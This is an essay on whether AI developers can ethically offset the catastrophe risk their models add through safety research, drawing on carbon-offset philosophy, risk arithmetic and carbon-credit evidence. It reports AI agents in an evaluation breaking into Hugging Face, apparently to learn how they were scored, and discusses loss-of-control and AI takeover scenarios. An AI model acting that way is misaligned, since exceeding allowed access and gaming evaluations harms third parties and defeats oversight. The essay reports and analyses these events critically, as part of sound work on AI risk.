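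Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, argues that not knowing who the victim will be is a poor defence for the offsetter. If anything, it adds an injustice, because nobody can then compensate the victim. He also thinks doing nothing is a sensible default. If you are unsure whether to buy a lottery ticket, having spent money all your life would be an odd reason to buy it.

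Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns about Shifting Harms* (2024), answers that there may be a default level of emissions without a default distribution of them. Offsets can return us to the default level, but nothing can return us to a default distribution, because even staying in bed affects how emissions are distributed. He compares this to having to keep your savings in one of two investment accounts that have similar expected returns but affect different people, so that you will affect somebody whichever you choose.

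Mintz-Woo's most useful suggestion for judging developers is a compromise under which moving harm from one person to another might be permissible if it reduces the total harm, but not if the total stays the same. On this view, a developer that exactly offsets the risk it adds should stay out of the industry, while one that lowers the overall risk may be justified in taking part.

### When everyone faces the same danger

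Human extinction would kill everyone, so if a developer's work as a whole lowers the chance of it, each person alive is safer. No one is spared at someone else's expense, as Sumaiya was at Jessica's. The objection that the people protected are not the people endangered therefore has much less force against a developer than against a traveller, as long as the danger and the protection both concern extinction.

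The protection may come too late for some of the people endangered. Suppose a model raises the risk in 2027, and the research meant to offset it starts to protect people in 2035. Several hundred million people will die of other causes in between, having lived with the extra danger and received none of the protection. Elson concedes that moving risk from later people to earlier ones could be unjust by his own standard, because their risks are no longer equal. He doubts that we know enough about the timing to condemn carbon offsets on this ground. Mintz-Woo is more confident that offsets lag behind, because trees take decades to absorb carbon, whereas a decision not to fly can affect prices almost at once.

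### Where the objection returns

Some catastrophes would spare part of humanity. A pandemic designed with a model's help might kill most people in countries with weak health systems and far fewer elsewhere. Suppose a developer adds 1.0 point of risk in each of two equally populous countries, and its safety work removes 1.8 points in the richer one and 0.2 in the poorer one. The average risk doesn't change, but people in the poorer country face 0.8 points more than before. The developer is in Greg's position, and a single global figure for net risk wouldn't show the increase in the poorer country.

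Models can also harm particular people long before any catastrophe. If a criminal uses a model to steal a woman's savings, the developer can't justify her loss by saying it has made extinction less likely. Elson's defence doesn't apply either, because it depends on nobody being able to identify the victim, and once the developer knows who she is, it can compensate her.

But it may not always be best to spend the money on the victims. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey imagines that Jennifer goes for drives that slightly raise the risk of cancer in a wealthy neighbourhood. She could spend $1,000 to remove the gas she has released there, or spend the same sum in a poor neighbourhood where cancer rates are 25 times as high. Berkey thinks she should help the poor neighbourhood, although she probably still owes the wealthy residents an apology. By contrast, *Why I Should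 Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that if offsetting our emissions fulfils even some of our duties to specific people, we have stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity.

Berkey assumes that Jennifer acted wrongly by driving there. His argument is about what a wrongdoer should do with limited money afterwards, so a developer can't use it to justify endangering people in the first place.

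Safety work may also benefit the developer more than anyone else. Training a model not to embarrass the company protects its sales but may do little for people who never use the model. Even if a developer's safety work reduces the risk to the public by as much as its models increase it, the developer keeps the profits and the public is no safer. If the developer has overestimated how much its safety work reduces risk, it still keeps the profits, and everyone else bears the extra risk.

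### What consent would add

If everyone's risk of the same harm is unchanged or lower, Elson's test suggests that people could reasonably accept what the developer does, and Deigan thinks this kind of offset doesn't require their agreement. But Deigan thinks consent matters when someone makes a harm worse in one respect and better in another. If one scale sets how intense a painful zap will be and another sets how long it will last, it would be wrong to move weights from one to the other without the victim's consent, even if you think the result is no worse overall. Likewise, a doctor may not amputate your right leg to save your left without your permission.

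A developer's safety work could reduce the chance that AI kills everyone while its models increase the chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Both outcomes are catastrophes, and someone might judge them equally bad, but people could reasonably disagree about which they would rather risk. A company has no authority to make that choice for them. If it can't get meaningful consent to trade one risk for the other, it should have to offset each separately.

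Consent could also justify an unequal distribution of risk. The poorer country in the example might accept an additional 0.8 points of risk in return for better hospitals that would save more lives than the added risk was expected to take. Without an agreement, the developer alone would have decided that some people should bear more danger so that others could bear less.

### Raising a risk and killing someone

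Even if a developer's safety work lowers everyone's overall risk, the developer's own model might still cause a catastrophe, and the people killed could have a complaint against the developer for their deaths.

Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk*, bases his account of offsetting on the difference between raising someone's chance of death and killing them. When Annie swaps the gunslinger's revolver, she makes Ben more likely to die, but there is no chance that *Annie* will kill him. Byrne calls this mere risk imposition. If she then steals a bullet, leaving Ben in no more danger than if she had stayed away, Byrne thinks she hasn't wronged him, even if the gunslinger kills him.

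The case where Annie fires a bullet into the air is different, because the bullet kills Ben. Byrne argues that an offset can prevent a *mere* risk imposition from wronging anyone, but can't do this for risk impositions in general.

His tentative explanation is that units of mere risk are interchangeable, like money in a bank account. If a philanthropist gives a charity $1,000 and later hacks into its account and takes $1,000, nobody can say that any particular remaining dollar came from him. Similarly, no part of Ben's chance of being shot by the gunslinger can be attributed to Annie. But if her own bullet kills him, there is the further fact that she killed him, and preventing other shots doesn't change that.

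Byrne uses this to give his own answer to the argument from chaotic weather. If Annie flies across the Atlantic and a storm later floods Ben's house, there is no fact about whether the house would have flooded if she had stayed home, because that depends on exactly what she would have done instead, down to how she moved her trowel in the garden. Byrne thinks Annie raised the risk of a flood but didn't flood the house, so she can avoid wronging Ben by removing as much carbon as she emitted. On this view, Elson's table rests on the mistaken assumption that there is a definite person whom the tornado would have hit.

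Byrne considers only cases in which the harm occurs, because he isn't sure whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone if no harm results. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't know whether harm will occur, so it has to treat wronging people as one of the risks.

### Would the developer have killed them?

To apply Byrne's thesis to a developer, we have to decide whether the developer would have killed the people whose deaths its model caused. Byrne doubts that anyone can fully define killing, but for hard cases he tentatively suggests asking whether the person *created* the risk of death by some particular means or only increased it.

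In one of Byrne's examples, a gunslinger is practising with blanks, and Annie secretly replaces one of them with a live round. He fires at Ben and kills him. Byrne thinks Annie killed Ben, even if there were 50,000 blanks and the chance of death was tiny, because there was no risk of his dying that way until she created it. In another example, Annie steals Ben's cycle helmet, and a car hits and kills him on his way home. Cyclists with helmets also die in crashes, so Annie only increased an existing risk, and Byrne tentatively concludes that she didn't kill him.

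It is hard to decide how to describe the means. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed people, we could say they died because an AI system got out of control. In that case, the developer may only have increased a danger that rival models already posed. We could also say they died because *this* system got out of control, in which case the developer created the danger. Byrne admits he has no general way to choose between such descriptions. He does reject some very narrow ones, since Annie would still have killed Ben if the gunslinger had moved the live round to another revolver.

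In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at working out how the evaluation scored them. Let us assume that nobody at OpenAI told them to do this.

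If OpenAI had also stopped an unrelated gang of hackers who were just as likely to break into Hugging Face that week, Hugging Face would have been at no greater risk of a break-in than if OpenAI had done nothing. It would still have a complaint against OpenAI that it wouldn't have against a company that had made hacking a little easier, because OpenAI's own system broke in.

Hackers already threatened Hugging Face, so if the means are described broadly, Byrne's test implies that OpenAI only increased a risk. That seems wrong. In his examples of mere risk imposition, the damage comes from something that Annie neither made nor operated, such as the gunslinger, the weather or a guest who bumps into a table. OpenAI built the agents and was running them. In that respect, the agents resemble the bullet that Annie fires into the air. She kills Ben with it even if other people's bullets already endangered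 him.

The main reason to doubt that a developer is responsible for an AI system's harm in the way a shooter is responsible for a bullet's is that the system, unlike a bullet, can choose what it does. Similarly, an employer isn't guilty of a burglary that an employee commits on his own initiative. But the employee is an adult who can answer for what he does, whereas an AI system's dispositions are produced by the developer's training. Unless an AI system can itself bear responsibility, treating it as a separate culprit would leave nobody to answer for the harm.

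Misuse is different, because another person decides to do the harm. If a terrorist already has a workable plan and a model makes it more likely to succeed, the developer resembles Annie when she swaps the revolvers, and Byrne's thesis would let the developer offset that risk. If the terrorist could have done nothing without the model, the developer looks more like Annie when she supplies the live round. The comparison isn't exact, since the gunslinger with the blanks, unlike the terrorist, doesn't mean to kill anyone, and many people would say that only the terrorist kills. If a rival copies a developer's published methods to build a dangerous model, the developer has probably only increased an existing risk.

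Offsetting is therefore more likely to succeed when other people do the harm than when a developer's own system does. If a developer loses control of its own model, there may also be nobody else to blame for the resulting catastrophe.

### Protection that comes too early or too late

Byrne adds a condition about timing. Two gunmen each plan to play Russian roulette with Ben on the same day, each with four bullets in eight chambers. In the morning, Annie steals two bullets from the first gunman, who fires and misses. She then gives the second gunman a revolver with only six chambers, and he shoots Ben dead.

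| What Annie does | Chance, as of that morning, that Ben dies | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) |
| Steals two bullets from the first gunman | 62.5% | 1 − (3/4 × 1/2) |
| Steals the bullets and swaps the second revolver | 75% | 1 − (3/4 × 1/3) |

(Byrne's preprint gives the middle figure as 16/64, or 25 per cent, but 62.5 per cent is correct.)

Annie's actions over the whole day do not change Ben's chance of death, but Byrne still thinks she wrongs him by swapping the revolver. By then the first gunman has already fired, so her theft of his bullets can no longer help Ben. Byrne argues that an offset works only if both the increase and the reduction in risk come before any of the risk has been resolved.

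He compares this to a charity shop with an honesty box. If Annie puts $10 in the box and leaves with a $10 dress, she has bought it. But if she donates $10 on Monday and takes a dress on Friday, she has made a gift and then stolen the dress.

Someone who cares only about net risk can reach Byrne's verdict about the second gunman by measuring risk from the time of each new choice instead of from the start of the day. When Annie makes her new choice in the afternoon, Ben's chance of death is 50 per cent if she leaves the revolver alone and about 67 per cent if she swaps it.

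A developer therefore can't offset new risk with past work against dangers that are now over. If its research helped people get through the last generation of models safely, that was good, but it doesn't entitle the developer to add risk with the next generation. The research counts against that new risk only if it still protects people.

Research that matures after a model's release can't offset the risk people have already faced. Suppose a model adds 2.0 points of risk, spread evenly over ten years, and the matching research takes three years to mature. By then, people have faced 0.6 points of the risk, so the research can offset at most the remaining 1.4. On a strict reading of Byrne's condition, it can't offset even those, because part of the risk came first. It seems more reasonable to treat each year's risk as imposed separately, so that the research can still offset the risk from later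 years.

Byrne thinks carbon offsets can meet the condition because emissions take years to affect the climate. But a model may be dangerous on the day of its release, or even earlier, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A developer that wants its research to count as an offset should therefore finish the research before it creates the danger.

### Adding to a harm that is already coming

Deigan draws the line differently. He starts with a harm that is coming whatever the agent does, and whose severity depends on some quantity. In his example, a villain has put 100 milligrams of poison in a well, and a woman who drinks from it will get a headache that is worse the more poison there is. A passer-by adds 10 more milligrams, along with an enzyme that neutralises at least that much. Deigan thinks this is permissible, provided the enzyme acts before she drinks.

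Byrne's verdict on the toxic boat trip suggests he would disagree. If the woman drinks some of the passer-by's poison, the passer-by has poisoned her, and neutralising somebody else's poison doesn't change that. Deigan accepts that an offsetter can do harm in such cases, but his rule forbids this only if the offsetter's *net* contribution to the harm is positive.

But he doesn't think people may replace one harm with another. If you stop a villain from zapping someone and then give her an identical zap yourself, you have done wrong, even though she is no worse off than if you had done nothing. The harm she suffers comes entirely from you, so your net contribution to it is positive.

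If a single developer's model caused a catastrophe, the case would be like the replacement zap, and Deigan and Byrne would agree that the developer couldn't excuse it by having prevented a different catastrophe. They might disagree about dangers that many companies contribute to. Suppose people gradually lose control over their institutions as they hand more decisions to AI systems from many developers. A developer that contributed to this loss, but reversed at least as much of it in time as it had caused, would satisfy Deigan's rule. On Byrne's account, it would still matter whether the developer itself had caused any particular harm.

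Deigan's rule is hard to extend to extinction because in his examples the harm is certain and only its severity varies, whereas with extinction only the chance varies. We could treat the chance of extinction as the quantity that a developer raises and lowers, but the rule would then also permit the replacement zap, because stopping the villain lowers the chance of a zap from 100 per cent to zero and zapping the victim yourself only returns it to 100 per cent.

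## Whether the two kinds of risk can be measured on one scale

To say that a developer's safety work cancels the risk from its capability work, we need a unit that measures both, a way to add amounts in that unit, and a reason to think that equal amounts matter equally. Carbon offsetting meets all three requirements fairly well. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes, tonnes can be added, and a tonne removed matters about as much as a tonne emitted at the same time, because each changes the climate by about the same amount.

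AI risk has no tonne. The invented ledger uses percentage points of catastrophe risk, but nobody has an instrument that reads them.

### What the unit could be

Computing power is the easiest candidate to count, and OpenAI used it in 2023 when it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to alignment research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require developers to spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on safety research. But compute measures how much effort goes into safety research, not how much that research reduces risk.

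Measuring compute also does not separate safety work from capability work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most research to mix the two. In its modelling, it assumes that the 25 per cent spent on safety would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent directly on capability work.

Percentage points are closer to what people care about, but they need a definition. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* presents an early calculator of the risk averted by each safety worker. One reader objected that existential risk doesn't come in percentages, and preferred to speak of the probability that life from Earth goes extinct. That is clearer, but it leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of AI. The definition also needs a time period, because adding one point of risk every year for a century is very different from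 adding one point in total.

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses this measure to ask whether a regulator could cap the hazard from AI without delaying progress by more than a year.

Hazards add up over time, so twelve months at 0.01 a month give a cumulative hazard of 0.12. Gan converts this into a chance of catastrophe with the formula 1 − e^(−0.12), which gives about 11 per cent. The answer is slightly below 12 per cent because the catastrophe can happen only once. A hazard can exceed 1. At the end of Gan's fastest scenario it reaches 1.2 a month, which would mean a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

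In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger has two sources. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and *step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−safety knowledge)**

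Adding about 0.69 units of knowledge halves the hazard of every later model. Capability work and safety work therefore change the same quantity, which is necessary for one to offset the other. But Gan writes that nobody has measured, in units of hazard, how fast safety research produces knowledge.

Gan bases the model's numbers on two judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the example, AI goes from automating all coding to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Strict limits on risk would lower this chance to about 40 per cent. Gan treats the limits as a 12-month pause for safety research, and calculates that each month of research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard for the pause to lower the risk that far. This figure can't be more reliable than the two guesses behind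 it, and Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgements, not estimates.

The conclusions depend heavily on this unmeasured rate. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the regulator's cap without any safety knowledge, so the hazard has to halve almost six times. At the assumed rate, with all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and reaching the cap takes 17.2 months, which is within the regulator's 30-month deadline. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. If the research produces nothing, rules that reserve compute for customers and safety research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they slow development and keep each dangerous model in use for longer.

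### Estimates of what safety research removes

A few people have published estimates of how much risk one safety researcher averts. Hazem (2026) made one in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, while choosing a career as a first-year university student. The estimate assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 per cent of its current level. That figure is the low end of a range of 5 to 10 per cent suggested in a comment on an internet forum. Hazem says nobody has measured this effect, and that its size largely determines whether the field of about 1,100 researchers lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3.

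We also need to know how large the risk is to convert a percentage cut into percentage points. Hazem used a figure of 0.75 per cent for the risk and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its published figure was 25 per cent, and Hazem added a correction. A 5 per cent cut removes less than 0.04 percentage points from a risk of 0.75 per cent, and 1.25 points from a risk of 25 per cent.

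*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* divides an assumed reduction in extinction risk by the number of researchers. Its median case is a 50 per cent chance that the field lowers the risk by five percentage points, shared among 2,500 researchers, or a thousandth of a percentage point each. Its cautious case is a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one point, shared among 10,000 researchers, which gives each a thousandth of the median figure. Neither calculation includes any evidence that a particular piece of research made a catastrophe less likely.

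Better evidence will be hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to assess what spending on existential risk reduction achieves. It rates randomised trials as "impossible" and natural experiments as "unlikely". It lists direct estimates of the reduction in risk as feasible with effort, but only "maybe" worth recommending.

Rough estimates can still help someone decide where to give. If every charity's estimate is ten times too high, the best charity still ranks first. But someone who wants to offset a harm needs an absolute amount, which a ranking doesn't supply, as a reader called Jason points out in a comment on Kaplan (2024), *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed*. If a developer overestimates the effect of its safety work tenfold, it may have chosen the best projects available and still have offset only a tenth of the risk it added.

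### Why percentage points do not simply add

Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk that someone misuses AI to cause a catastrophe, and an independent 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe from loss of control. The chance of avoiding both is 90 per cent of 90 per cent, or 81 per cent, so the total risk is 19 per cent. Adding the two risks gives 20 per cent, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which both catastrophes happen.

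| Risk from loss of control | Risk from misuse | Chance of avoiding both | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 19% |
| 10% | 5% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

In the first two rows, halving the misuse risk lowers the total risk by 4.5 points. In the last two, the same work lowers it by only 2.5 points because, half the time, people who escape misuse would lose control of AI anyway. So a developer can't say how much its work against misuse has lowered the total risk without also estimating the risk from loss of control.

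Comparing changes in percentage points can make a developer's risks seem to balance when they don't. Suppose its models raise loss-of-control risk from 50 to 55 per cent, and its safety work lowers misuse risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Both changes are five points, but if the two risks are independent, the total rises from 55 to 57.25 per cent. To keep the total at 55 per cent, the developer would have to eliminate misuse risk.

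Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, and found that they spread the money too evenly when they should have spent more on the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In one example, the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4 and 40 per cent. Raising the first chance from 4 to 9 per cent does more good than raising the second from 40 to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 per cent rather than 3.2. The researchers suggest that people should compare complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of judging one measure at a time. The same advice would suit anyone checking a developer's account of the risks it adds and removes.

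The problem mostly goes away if the risks are small. Elga, replying to a reader, calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement in the first is worth only about 10 per cent more than the same improvement in the second. If the loss-of-control risk in the example rose from 10 to 15 per cent instead of from 50 to 55, the total would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

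Measuring risk as cumulative hazard avoids the problem even when the risks are large, because the hazards of independent dangers add. Halving the misuse risk removes 0.054 of cumulative hazard in both halves of the table. A developer that adds 0.054 elsewhere leaves the total risk unchanged, however large the other dangers are. However, a reduction in hazard can be mistaken for an equal reduction in the probability of catastrophe. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) says that a month's delay is worth 1 per cent if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. That lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points if the risk is 10 per cent, but by only about 0.25 points if it is 75 per cent.

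Even hazards can't simply be added if the dangers are connected. A criminal might steal a model that then escapes the criminal's control, or one weakness in training might make a model both easy to misuse and hard to control. In the first two rows of the table, halving the misuse risk would lower the total by five points if the two catastrophes could never both happen, but would not lower it at all if misuse could cause a catastrophe only where people would have lost control anyway.

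A further difficulty is that developers who work together can each claim full credit for the result. Kaplan describes three people who cooperate to spare one animal from factory farming. Each can truthfully say that the animal would have suffered without their help. But if each uses this to offset harm to another animal, they have together claimed credit for sparing three animals when they spared only one. Suppose that three developers likewise create a safety standard that lowers the risk by 0.9 points and that needed all three of them. If each relies on the full 0.9 to justify adding 0.9 points of its own, the risk rises by a net 1.8 points.

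One remedy is the Shapley value, which is each participant's average contribution across all the orders in which they could have joined. It would give each developer 0.3 points. Kaplan doesn't find it fully satisfactory, because it also gives credit to people whose help wasn't needed. If two people work on a project that either could have finished alone, each gets half the credit. Kaplan tentatively suggests using the smaller of the Shapley value and the difference the person actually made.

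Chappell replied that we can keep counting the difference each person makes, as long as we count all of it. If the other two will treat the project as permission to do more harm, anyone who joins it helps cause that harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its partners will use a shared standard to justify riskier models should include the extra risk in its own calculation.

### Whether an offset must hold with confidence

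Suppose a developer's new model is certain to add 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and its research has a one-in-ten chance of removing 20. On average, the research removes as much risk as the model adds. But nine times in ten it removes nothing, and everyone is left with the extra risk.

People's chance of survival depends on the average risk across the possible outcomes. If the risk starts at 30 per cent, it will be 32 per cent if the research fails and 12 per cent if it succeeds. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the average is still 30 per cent.

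A developer should still want its expected reduction in risk to exceed the risk it adds, because such a small chance of success is easy to misestimate. If the true chance is one in 20, the developer has raised the risk by one percentage point.

Jason considers people who want to be 99 per cent confident that they have offset the harm they do. They could combine several projects, since three independent projects that each have an 80 per cent chance of success give a 99.2 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A developer relying on long shots would need 44 independent projects with a one-in-ten chance each to reach 99 per cent. Safety projects are also seldom independent, since many rely on the same assumptions about how future models will work.

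A project that might do harm is worse still for this purpose. Jason notes that someone who thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that a project is harmful overall can't be 99 per cent confident that it helps. Mo Putera, commenting on Hazem's estimate, reported the default settings of a calculator by the research group Rethink Priorities. For a small project on AI misalignment, the defaults are a 96.4 per cent chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70 per cent chance that it is good. That leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that the project helps and a 1.1 per cent chance that it does harm. Users can change these settings, but on the defaults a developer could not be 99 per cent confident that any single project of this kind helps.

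Requiring 99 per cent confidence for all safety work would be a mistake, though, because developers should choose that work by its expected effect. The requirement would give no credit for lobbying for a law with a one-in-ten chance of passing, however much good the law would do. It would also push developers towards small, reliable projects when a riskier one might make people much safer.

A confidence requirement makes more sense as a rule about when to add the risk. In the example, the developer could do the research first and build the model only if the research succeeded. The risk would then stay at 30 per cent nine times in ten and fall to 12 per cent otherwise. That averages 28.2 per cent, which is 1.8 points lower than if the developer built at once. So an offset that matches the added risk in expectation doesn't justify building now if the developer could first find out whether the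 offset works.

A developer might reply that it can't do the research without the new model. If so, it must choose between doing both, a gamble whose expected gains and losses cancel out, and doing neither. Given how little anyone knows about the odds, the expected gains would have to exceed the losses by a wide margin before people had reason to prefer the gamble.

### When the risks are of different kinds

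Two risks can be measured in the same unit and still differ greatly in how much they matter. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company might, for example, have to keep its existential risk below 1 per cent a month. It admits that this is enormously high in one sense, since US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The suggested limit for AI companies is roughly 14,000 times as high per hour. But that comparison covers only how likely the two failures are, and an existential catastrophe would be far worse than the loss of an aircraft.

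Two kinds of risk can be measured on one scale if they lead to the same outcome. People in danger of extinction have little reason to care how it would happen, just as they have little reason to care which company's model is to blame. A developer that makes extinction through misuse less likely but extinction through loss of control more likely can therefore compare the two changes on one scale, provided it does the arithmetic correctly.

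Weighing either risk against the risk of concentrated power is harder. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their model weights without government help. Suppose a developer responds by moving its work into a single project under government control. Thieves and terrorists are less likely to get the model, but a few officials now control the most powerful AI in the world, and they might use it to stay in power permanently.

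Safety rules can involve a similar trade-off. The AI Futures Project warns that governments could abuse limits based on assessments of each company's risk, because those assessments are subjective. It thinks a rule that fixed every company's compute shares would be harder to use against a particular company.

A single figure for catastrophe risk hides these trades. If permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe, adding its probability to that of extinction assumes, without argument, that a percentage point of one is as bad as a percentage point of the other. Experts seem wary of relying on one measure. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts, who generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

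### The small-improvement test

Philosophers call two things incommensurable when they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*), but they disagree about what that means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers call two things incommensurable if we can't say how *much* better one is than the other. For example, oatmeal may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal, though nobody can say by how many units. Others, including Joseph Raz, call two things incommensurable only if neither is better and they aren't equal.

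Philosophers use small improvements to distinguish options we can't rank from options that are equally good. Suppose you can't decide between a job as a teacher and a job as a carpenter. If the two were equally good for you, raising the teaching salary by £100 a year would be enough for you to choose teaching, as it would between two identical teaching jobs. Most people would still be undecided, so the jobs weren't equally good, even though neither was better.

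The same test applies to a developer. Suppose its work makes a catastrophe from misuse 2 percentage points less likely and permanent tyranny 2 points more likely. After careful thought, you can't say whether this leaves the world better or worse than if the developer had done nothing. Now suppose it does slightly more safety work, so that a misuse catastrophe becomes 2.1 points less likely while the risk of tyranny stays the same. This outcome is better than the first. If the first was exactly as good as the developer doing nothing, the second must be better than doing nothing. If you still can't say whether it is, the original changes in risk didn't balance, and the safety work didn't cancel the added risk.

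The hesitation in this example seems to come from the difference between tyranny and mass death, so better estimates wouldn't remove it. The example stipulates the amounts of risk, and most people would probably still hesitate. If both risks were risks of extinction, the extra tenth of a point would be enough for anyone to decide. Uncertainty is a serious objection to using the test on real developers, though, because their effects on risk are so hard to estimate. The two sides could be exactly equal, and we could be too uncertain about the amounts to notice when a small improvement makes one side better.

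According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" to mean the same thing, so on his view we can't compare the two options in such cases. Chang thinks we sometimes can, and that options may be "on a par", which is different from being better, worse or equal. Yeoh (2025) uses Chang's idea in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* to criticise people who rank all possible futures on a single scale of welfare. A developer's claim to have cancelled a risk requires the two options to be equal, and on both views options that fail the test are not equal.

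We can still compare different kinds of risk in some cases. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a post about training AI on human feedback, borrows an example from Chang about justice and mercy. Even if those two values have no common scale, the justice of a state's policy of proportionate punishment clearly does more for its political legitimacy than the mercy of one traffic warden who decides not to write a ticket. Similarly, if a developer halved a 10 per cent risk of extinction and made tyranny very slightly more likely, almost everyone would call that an improvement. The comparison becomes difficult when the gains and losses are closer, and they are closest when a developer aims for a net risk of exactly zero.

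### Trading unlike risks every day

One reply is that people trade one kind of risk for another all the time. A patient with a painful back may accept a small chance of dying in surgery. Regulators go further and put a price on risk. In a draft of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) says that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes it worth $100,000 to spare one person a 1 per cent risk of death. He adds that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. If governments can weigh deaths against schooling, travel and income, it seems odd to claim that nobody can weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of concentrated power.

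Raz could accept all of this. Boot (2017) reports that he thinks incommensurability is everywhere but doesn't prevent people from making rationally justified choices. The patient can have good reasons for choosing surgery without believing that her pain equals a particular chance of death. If a slightly safer operation wouldn't have made the choice any easier, she wasn't choosing between equals. People's willingness to trade unlike risks shows that such trades can be reasonable, but a developer that claims to offset a risk is also claiming that its safety work reduces risk by at least as much as it adds.

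Official prices also cover only a narrow range of risks. A regulator can use the same figure for car crashes and air pollution because it is comparing deaths with deaths, but nobody has a comparable price for a percentage point of risk of permanent tyranny. The figure also describes what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, and few people would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death. The method is hard to apply even to a 1 per cent risk, because Jones's price for avoiding one, $100,000, is more than the average American's share of a year's national income.

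A regulator's price is also public, applies to everyone and can change after an election. A developer that decides for itself how much misuse prevention makes up for a given increase in the risk of concentrated power has an interest in setting that amount low. AI company staff have the same interest when they guess how large a donation would make up for their work.

A developer doesn't need a common scale if it offsets each kind of risk separately, as it should if people haven't consented to trading one for another. If misuse, loss of control or permanent tyranny becomes less likely and none becomes more likely, the world is safer however the three are weighted. This test is stricter than comparing total risk, and the move into a government project would fail it. But it requires only an estimate of each risk, which is already hard, and the developer can't choose weights that favor its own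 case.

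## Whether safety work lowers risk once everyone responds to it

Researchers can test how a safety technique affects one model, but they can't test how it affects the risk people face, because rival companies, customers and governments will all change their behaviour once the technique exists. Carbon markets have had a similar problem for 25 years, and their record is evidence of how well organisations estimate their own offsets.

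### Four tests of an offset

A carbon credit is supposed to stand for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project removed or kept out of the atmosphere. Critics apply four main tests to these credits, and each has a counterpart for safety work.

| Test | A carbon credit passes if | Safety work passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | the project needed the money from selling credits | the research, safeguard or law would not have come about anyway |
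| Leakage | the project does not push emissions somewhere else | the danger does not move to another company, country or model |
| Permanence | the carbon stays out of the air, with no later fire or logging | the protection works on later models and nobody abandons it |
| Double counting | only one party counts the reduction towards a target | only one developer uses the reduction to justify adding risk |

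Some of developers' safety commitments have already proved impermanent. Anthropic's promise to pause if its protections were inadequate lasted from 2023 until February 2026, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Safety work can also cause leakage. If a developer trains its model to refuse help with cyberattacks, some attackers will switch to an open model and remove its guardrails. And when Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like its own, those two companies will naturally count the same precautions as theirs.

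### How carbon credits have done

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) estimated how many carbon credits represented real emission reductions. They searched almost 65,000 records for studies that compared projects with a credible baseline, such as similar forests, households without a new stove, or a chemical plant's earlier output. They found 14 such studies, covering 2,346 projects. The projects and methods studied had produced 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued, and 812 million of them probably represented no real reduction.

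The results varied by type of project. Plants that destroyed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, achieved 68 per cent of the reductions they claimed. The figure was 25 per cent for projects to prevent deforestation and 11 per cent for cleaner cooking stoves. Chinese wind farms and American forest management projects achieved no reductions that the studies could detect.

The wind farms failed on additionality. They earned much more from electricity than from credits, so the credits seldom decided whether anyone built them. Safety research that makes money has the same weakness. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post about how to judge such research, warns donors that paying for work an AI company might publish within a couple of months is "much less useful". A developer's own research may also be less additional than it looks, since some of its researchers would have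 done similar work at a university or another company.

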